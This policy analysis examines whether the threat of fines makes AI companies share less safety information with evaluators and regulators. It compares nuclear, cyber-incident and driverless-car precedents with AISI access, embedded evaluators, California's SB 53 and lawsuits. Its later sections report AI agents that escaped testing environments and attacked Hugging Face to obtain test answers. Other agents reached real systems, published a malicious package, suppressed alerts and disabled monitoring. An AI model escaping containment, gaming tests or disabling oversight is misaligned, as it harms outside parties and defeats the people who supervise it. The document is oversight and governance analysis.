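The Critical Mass ruling kept INPO's reports from the public but left the NRC free to read and act on them, so it is a precedent for confidentiality but not for immunity. INPO kept sharing reports with the NRC even though the NRC could fine its members. It had insisted only that campaigners, journalists and opposing lawyers not see them. An AI company might have the same priorities, particularly if it feared lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets more than a regulator's fine.

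### Use limits for cyber incidents

A company under cyber attack needs help within hours, and government experts want to know how the attackers got in so that they can warn others. But the company may have broken the law by failing to protect its customers' data properly, so its lawyers may advise it to tell the government as little as possible until they know what penalties it could face.

#### Australia's law of 2024

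In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law limiting how the government may use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. The law covers information given to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that helps victims of attacks, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official who organises the government's response. They may pass the information on only for listed purposes, such as containing the attack. A regulator that receives it may not use it to bring a civil case against the company that supplied it.

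The law does not give the company a safe harbour. Suppose a retailer tells the directorate that it did not install a security update and that attackers used the gap to steal customer records. The privacy regulator cannot use that conversation to build a case. But it can still use its own powers to ask the retailer whether it had installed the update, and fine the retailer based on the answer. The limit also does not protect the company from prosecution for most crimes.

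Arlen and Kraakman doubted that firms would rely on a use limit, because officials would have to ignore what they already knew. The Australian arrangement partly avoids this problem by giving the information to a different body. Investigators at the privacy regulator may never learn what the retailer told the directorate, so they would not have to ignore it. Combining a use limit with separation is more convincing than using either alone.

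The evidence that companies had been withholding information was mostly anecdotal. Rachel Noble, then the directorate's head, told a parliamentary committee in June 2021 about a well-known company that had suffered a serious attack. The directorate learned of it from the news and spent nearly a week negotiating with lawyers for basic information. After two weeks it could still offer only general advice, and three months later attackers struck the company again. Officials and businesses made similar complaints about cautious lawyers when the government consulted on the use limit.

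Noble's story shows that a company's silence can do harm, but it does not show that fear of a regulator caused the silence. The company may have worried more about lawsuits from customers or the effect on its share price, and the use limit does little to reduce either risk. At the time, the committee was considering a bill to compel operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, and the story supported that bill just as well. Parliament passed the bill later that year, and operators now have to report the most serious incidents within 12 hours. Since May 2025, most businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have also had to report any ransom they pay to attackers within 72 hours. Australia has therefore expanded both mandatory reporting and the protection for those who report, as Denmark did.

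Early figures are weak evidence of whether the use limit worked. In the year to June 2025, the directorate responded to more than 1,200 incidents, 11% more than in the year before. But the limit was in force for only about seven months of that year, and attacks may have become more frequent. A better test would be whether companies now contact the directorate sooner after discovering an attack and give it more technical detail.

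#### Britain's agreement between agencies

Britain has tried something similar without a new law. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps victims of cyber attacks and has no power to fine them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data-protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2023 the two signed a memorandum in which the NCSC agreed to seek a company's consent before passing the ICO any information the company had shared in confidence.

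The ICO agreed to encourage companies to work with the NCSC and to consider how doing so might reduce a fine. Companies therefore have a reason to talk to the NCSC as well as some reassurance that it is safe. Like the FAA's waiver, the possible reduction is an incentive only because the ICO can impose large fines. Companies are still legally required to tell the ICO about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The memorandum is an agreement that the two bodies could revise, so it is a weaker commitment than the Danish or Australian statutes.

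The ICO has since given credit for cooperation in at least two large cases. In March 2025 it fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million, about half the £6.09 million it had first proposed. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, down from £45 million. In both cases it listed engagement with the NCSC among several reasons for the reduction, but did not specify how much of the reduction was for that engagement.

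These decisions make the promised discount more believable to the next company that is attacked. They cannot show that the memorandum has changed anyone's behaviour, because the attacks on Advanced (August 2022) and Capita (March 2023) happened before the two agencies signed it. Both companies decided to work with the NCSC while they faced a possible fine and before either agency had formally promised them anything.

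## What AI companies have shared with evaluators and with regulators

AI companies have given unreleased models and details of their safeguards to testers that cannot fine them. But the access they gave AISI rose and fell between 2023 and 2026 while its powers stayed the same, so the absence of penalties cannot explain the changes. Their dealings with the EU AI Office, which is backed by penalties, are mostly confidential, which prevents a proper comparison.

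### AISI's access from 2023 to early 2026

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading companies and several governments backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The plan was not legally binding and did not specify how early testers would get a model or how much of it they would see.

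The promises produced little at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given AISI anything close to pre-release access. Fear of fines does not explain this well, because Britain had no frontier AI law to enforce. The companies gave Politico other reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to separate checks in every country.

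Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of o3, its next major reasoning model, had received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the versions it was considering for launch.

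The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "in-depth model access" from Anthropic and OpenAI, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies had not made public. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, as part of this work, it had let AISI's testers use models without the usual safeguards, turn individual defences on and off, and read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

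A company that feared punishment would be reluctant to hand over such material, because testers can use it to find faults. But the material also makes the testing more useful to the company. A tester who can turn off a chatbot's defences one at a time can tell the company which one to repair, whereas an outsider who gets a dangerous answer knows only that the defences failed.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI, which tests models that companies share voluntarily, published an evaluation of those abilities in April 2026.

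### The shutdown of June 2026

CAISI also began working with the companies through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. A year later its testers found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

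The Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, can respond severely to a security problem. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to one by telling Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

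The information that reportedly led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order followed within about a day. Rasser traces the order to Amazon's findings and does not suggest that Anthropic provoked it by confiding in a government tester. Officials may have had other evidence, since Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

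The episode is therefore not a known case of a government punishing an AI company for its own disclosures. It could still make companies warier of CAISSI, because jailbreaks are among the things government testers look for, and the centre's parent department had responded to one by forcing a company to withdraw its products.

Keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic, though, because Amazon found the weakness without its help. In the economic models, a company gains less from hiding a fault when others are likely to discover it. It might even do better to have a government tester examine its safeguards first, so that it could answer a rival's claim with an official result. Rasser notes that it remained unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's findings.

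The shutdown is also a poor guide to how companies would respond to an ordinary fine. Companies can estimate an expected penalty only if they know what conduct will be punished, and no published rule said that a jailbreak of this kind would lead to an export restriction. The order's legal basis was also uncertain, and an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models could be used. Some observers might therefore see the June order as retaliation, although Rasser's case for a formal review process does not depend on the government's motive.

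### American control over who sees a model

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked both companies to keep new models from AISI, which tests models for the British government, until American agencies had tested them.

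Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. An official quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Neither reported reason concerned AISI's powers or conduct.

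Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn its request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release.

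A British regulator with a legal right to demand models might have done better than AISI, because the companies could have told the White House that British law left them no choice. It might also have done worse, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government had shown in June that it could stop them from selling a model abroad.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also covered the request that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House. The request matters more to companies because what they tell the centre may go straight to the officials who decide who can have their models.

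The official Stan quotes said it is policy for the United States to review "every new frontier model" before other countries do. If so, the shutdown did not stop companies from submitting models to the US government. But companies that have just seen officials take a rival's products offline may not feel free to refuse, so their continued cooperation is weak evidence of what they would share without pressure.

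### What the EU AI Office has seen

Much less is public about the EU AI Office. Its staff must protect companies' confidential information under the AI Act. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record which models the office has asked to examine or how much it has received, so they don't know whether it saw the same models as AISI, or saw them as early.

The rules suggest that evaluators tend to get information earlier than regulators. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, a company sends the Office a safety report on each of its most capable models by the time it releases the model in the EU. AISI's agreements have often let its staff test a model before release. A regulator that receives a report on release day may know more about a company's procedures than a tester with a few weeks' access to the model, but it has less opportunity to find a fault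 before the public can use the model.

A fair comparison would need to account for when each body first received each model, which version it received, and whether the safeguards could be turned off. It would also need to separate the period before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine makers of general-purpose models or compel access, from the months since. A company that gave the Office little in 2025 was not reacting to fines already in force, though it might have been anticipating them.

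Anthropic and OpenAI have both let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examine sensitive internal systems, even though METR provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office. This is evidence against the idea that companies avoid anyone connected with a regulator. The companies presumably rely on METR to keep what it learns confidential. A use limit would have to give companies similar trust that what they share with one half of a government won't be used against them by the other.

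### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have given private evaluators the deepest access on public record. Until recently, they tightly controlled these evaluators' work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing research from their work. Anything an evaluator produced by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. In return, some evaluators received early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning.

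*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that even good access to a nearly finished model is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger often depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo believes tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

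In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that evaluators would be free to publish key findings without editorial control, including what access the company had refused. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). It added METR in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and OpenAI named four organisations in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

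| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Risk assessments, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
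| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other publication terms | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
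| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the details of METR's access to Anthropic. OpenAI also agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

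METR has the broadest role of the three in the table. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a much smaller one. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will send its full findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It is taking no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

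The right to describe what the company withheld is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, which treated even their own terms as confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. It gives a company more reason to share information, because readers will learn if it refuses. But readers still cannot check a conclusion without the evidence for it.

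#### What Anthropic withheld from the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the set categories that EconoTimes describes.

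Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This commercial motive is enough to explain the secrecy, so a promise not to fine the company would not have changed it. Nuclear operators similarly shared incident reports with their regulator on condition that the public did not see them. METR saw the evidence even though its readers could not, so companies may be much more open with an evaluator that keeps their commercial secrets than with one that publishes everything.

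#### Who may talk to the evaluators

OpenAI was more cautious about letting evaluators talk to its staff. Apollo's team can talk to people the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

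Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator would also be most likely to hear early doubts this way, and penalties seem most likely to suppress that kind of information. OpenAI restricted these conversations even though the evaluators have no power to punish it, so fear of fines cannot be the only obstacle to sharing early doubts. The company might worry about leaks, lawsuits, or an employee's unconfirmed suspicion appearing in the press.

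OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

Another difficulty is evaluators' independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But in announcing its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent work. The auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once a central fund paid them and factories could no longer choose them. No AI evaluator in these programmes has an equivalent arrangement, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who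 enter its offices.

### Why companies cooperated

AISI had no power to fine companies in early 2024, when most of them gave it little access, in 2025, when they gave it a great deal, or in September 2026, when it lost access. The lack of penalties might have been necessary for the greater access, since companies might have refused it to a regulator. But it did not guarantee access, and it does not explain why access changed.

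AISI's expertise probably explains part of the improvement. By late 2026 it had identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and had recruited leading researchers despite paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A company that shares its secrets with such evaluators benefits by learning about serious faults before launch. A regulator could offer the same service if it hired equally good people, so this is a reason to hire skilled staff and only indirectly a reason to separate testing from enforcement. Separation would help if such researchers were less willing to work for an agency that imposes fines.

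Governments can also offer classified knowledge. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. A private company cannot easily test this alone, because much of the information is classified. The need for classified knowledge gives companies a reason to cooperate with government testers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR, a private nonprofit, broad access to its internal tools.

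Concern for reputation fits the timing of the private arrangements better. Amodei made his promise in the week after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI made its promise while details of the Hugging Face attack were alarming the public. Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions it cannot fully explain in public. Once one leading company had invited evaluators in, rivals that refused would have looked secretive.

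Companies may also have wanted to prevent new laws. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted their closer ties with British and American testers as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. A year later, Ough suggested that Amodei's plan might last because it could keep legislators from intervening. The companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling that pledge, although nobody was forcing it to act.

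If this is right, voluntary disclosure partly depends on the possibility of penalties. Suppose giving a tester access costs a company €1 million a year, and refusing would raise by five percentage points the chance of a law that would cost it €50 million. Refusing would then cost it an expected €2.5 million, so the company cooperates. It would lose this reason to cooperate if the government promised never to legislate, or once the law had passed. After the law passed, the government would need a legal right of access or another incentive for companies to cooperate.

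The evidence that companies cooperate to avoid regulation is circumstantial. They seldom admit to this motive, and the same events that made new laws more likely also threatened their reputations. A resignation, a security scandal and demands for government action all came in September 2026, and that month alone doesn't show which of them led the companies to cooperate.

Disclosure can also make new rules more likely. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic raised concern that leading companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, and that some people in the field called for regulation against it. METR has no power to punish Anthropic, but its report could contribute to a law that restricts the company's most valuable research. This resembles the ratchet effect. If Anthropic gives METR less evidence for its next assessment, or redacts more of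 it, that would suggest a company can become guarded even with an evaluator that has no connection to enforcement.

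## How AI companies have met duties backed by penalties

California's SB 53 was the first American law under which leading AI companies can be fined for breaking their safety promises, and it has been in force for less than a year. In that time, companies' most important disclosures have been about incidents that the state did not require them to report. California has also sued OpenAI, but under older laws.

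### What the laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

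New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the two new laws take effect at the start of 2027 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

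| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU AI Office, under the code of practice |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
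| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for larger companies. A company could, however, commit several violations.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standard for these disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers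 and the attorney general's suspicions.

The requirements were weak partly because no law could have passed otherwise. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended combining companies' own disclosures with third-party evaluation, an approach they called "trust but verify". An earlier Californian bill would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding bills likewise failed across the states, while bills that mirrored what companies already did became law.

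### Conduct under voluntary promises

Before these laws, companies had made similar promises to governments with no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. They used only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

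The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company might have had good security without disclosing it, so a zero means that outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

Some companies also published late. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report, and published one some weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and released the framework in August. Neither company paid a fine. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a new frontier model in California without the required report could be fined.

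In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
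|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, so most could have promised much more without inventing new practices. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They also tended to qualify important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

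These scores cannot be compared with those for the White House promises, because the two studies used different criteria and one graded conduct while the other graded documents. A company may do more or less than its framework promises. But both studies describe companies that were doing far less than they could have when they faced no threat of fines, so in December 2025 there was little effort beyond compliance for SB 53 to displace.

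### How frameworks changed once the law applied

SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to retest its models every three months, and another promises to retest them "as appropriate". If both wait six months, the state can easily show that the first broke its promise but would struggle to prove that the second did. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, which gives companies another reason to draft cautiously.

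In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. The framework covers cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over models. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law. Keeping the two separate may limit the company's liability under SB 53 to the promises in the compliance document.

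In February 2026 Anthropic also revised its voluntary policy, weakening its most important commitment and expanding its public reporting. The old version committed the company not to train or release a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. Under the new one, a delay depends on conditions such as whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic also promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which goes beyond what SB 53 requires.

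There is little reason to blame SB 53 for the weaker commitment. Anthropic cited competition and the lack of wider regulation, and the commitment was in the voluntary document, where SB 53's fines were least likely to apply. Stelling and colleagues found several cases of other companies loosening their promises before the law took effect, often without a clear reason. The practice continued in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute warned that many leading developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reported. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

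In February 2026, in the first public dispute over compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyber attacks, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the company as claiming that the framework does not mean what it appears to mean. By early December, California had announced no fine under SB 53 in this or any other case.

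### Incidents that companies did not have to report

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

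In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, and it was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest reporting requirement to meet. At a committee hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

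Nobody outside government and the companies knows how many incident reports have been made under California's SB 53. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, as the text published by Counsel Stack shows, and officials may redact reports before passing them to legislators, according to CalMatters (2025).

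Companies published a good deal anyway:

- OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It published a fuller account in August and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, write their own.
- Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had reached real systems during hacking exercises, although it had told them that they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.
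- Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to Mission Local. The disclosures show that companies may volunteer damaging information in a state that can fine them, but they are weakened as evidence of candour because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and would probably have learned its source. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. The investigators OpenAI let in had also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, warn that the known incidents are only those that were disclosed, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave.

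SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company can therefore report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena warn that such reporting rules encourage companies to skip or weaken their assessments unless the law also sets a minimum for them. Arlen and Kraakman described this problem, in which a firm avoids creating evidence against itself.

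After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A wider duty to report would have added little burden for OpenAI, which had already made the incident public, and would have applied to its competitors too. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he set out the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

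### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. On 16 November he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits misleading business practices, and under public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not.

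According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the company had voluntarily disclosed at most a third of them. It gave the higher figure in response to an investigation by an official who could punish it.

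Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and gave little detail in response to his subpoenas, supplying public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If his account is right, OpenAI was more guarded with a prosecutor than with its embedded evaluators, who could not punish it. That is consistent with the claim that penalties reduce information sharing. Fear of a penalty may not be the only reason. OpenAI had agreed with the evaluators on what they could publish, whereas material it gives a prosecutor may come out in court.

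OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies' lawyers are likely to notice that a voluntary report became part of a lawsuit.

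The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it found that one defendant had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

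Days earlier, four nonprofits had filed a separate suit under the same competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders, not fines. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suits like this give executives a reason to speak less openly about danger, but a company selling shares can also face liability for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus.

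### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

No regulator is known to have punished an AI developer for withholding information under the new laws. The closest precedent is the case of a driverless car company that had a clear duty to report but left out the most damaging fact.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. The next day Cruise played a video of the crash to officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles but did not mention the dragging. The department said it learned of it from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

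The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Fines followed in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for incomplete reports
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with the cost of taking the cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

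Cruise had an obvious reason to hide the dragging, because officials could suspend its permits if they thought its cars unsafe. Lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, whom Cruise hired to investigate, found that its managers had also been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. The lawyers criticised the company's hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials. They concluded that staff had meant to let the video show what had happened, without explaining it themselves.

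The concealment failed because there was a victim, a video and more than one agency asking questions. A later operator could see that hiding such a crash was likely to have worse consequences than admitting it. If an AI company's agents disable a monitor on the company's own network, no pedestrian is injured, and there may be no evidence outside the company. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California would first have to discover that a statement was false.

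### What a fair before-and-after test would need

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models for four months. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The attack on Hugging Face happened midway through SB 53's first year and changed what the public, legislators and investors expected companies to disclose, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 would mix the law's effect with the attack's.

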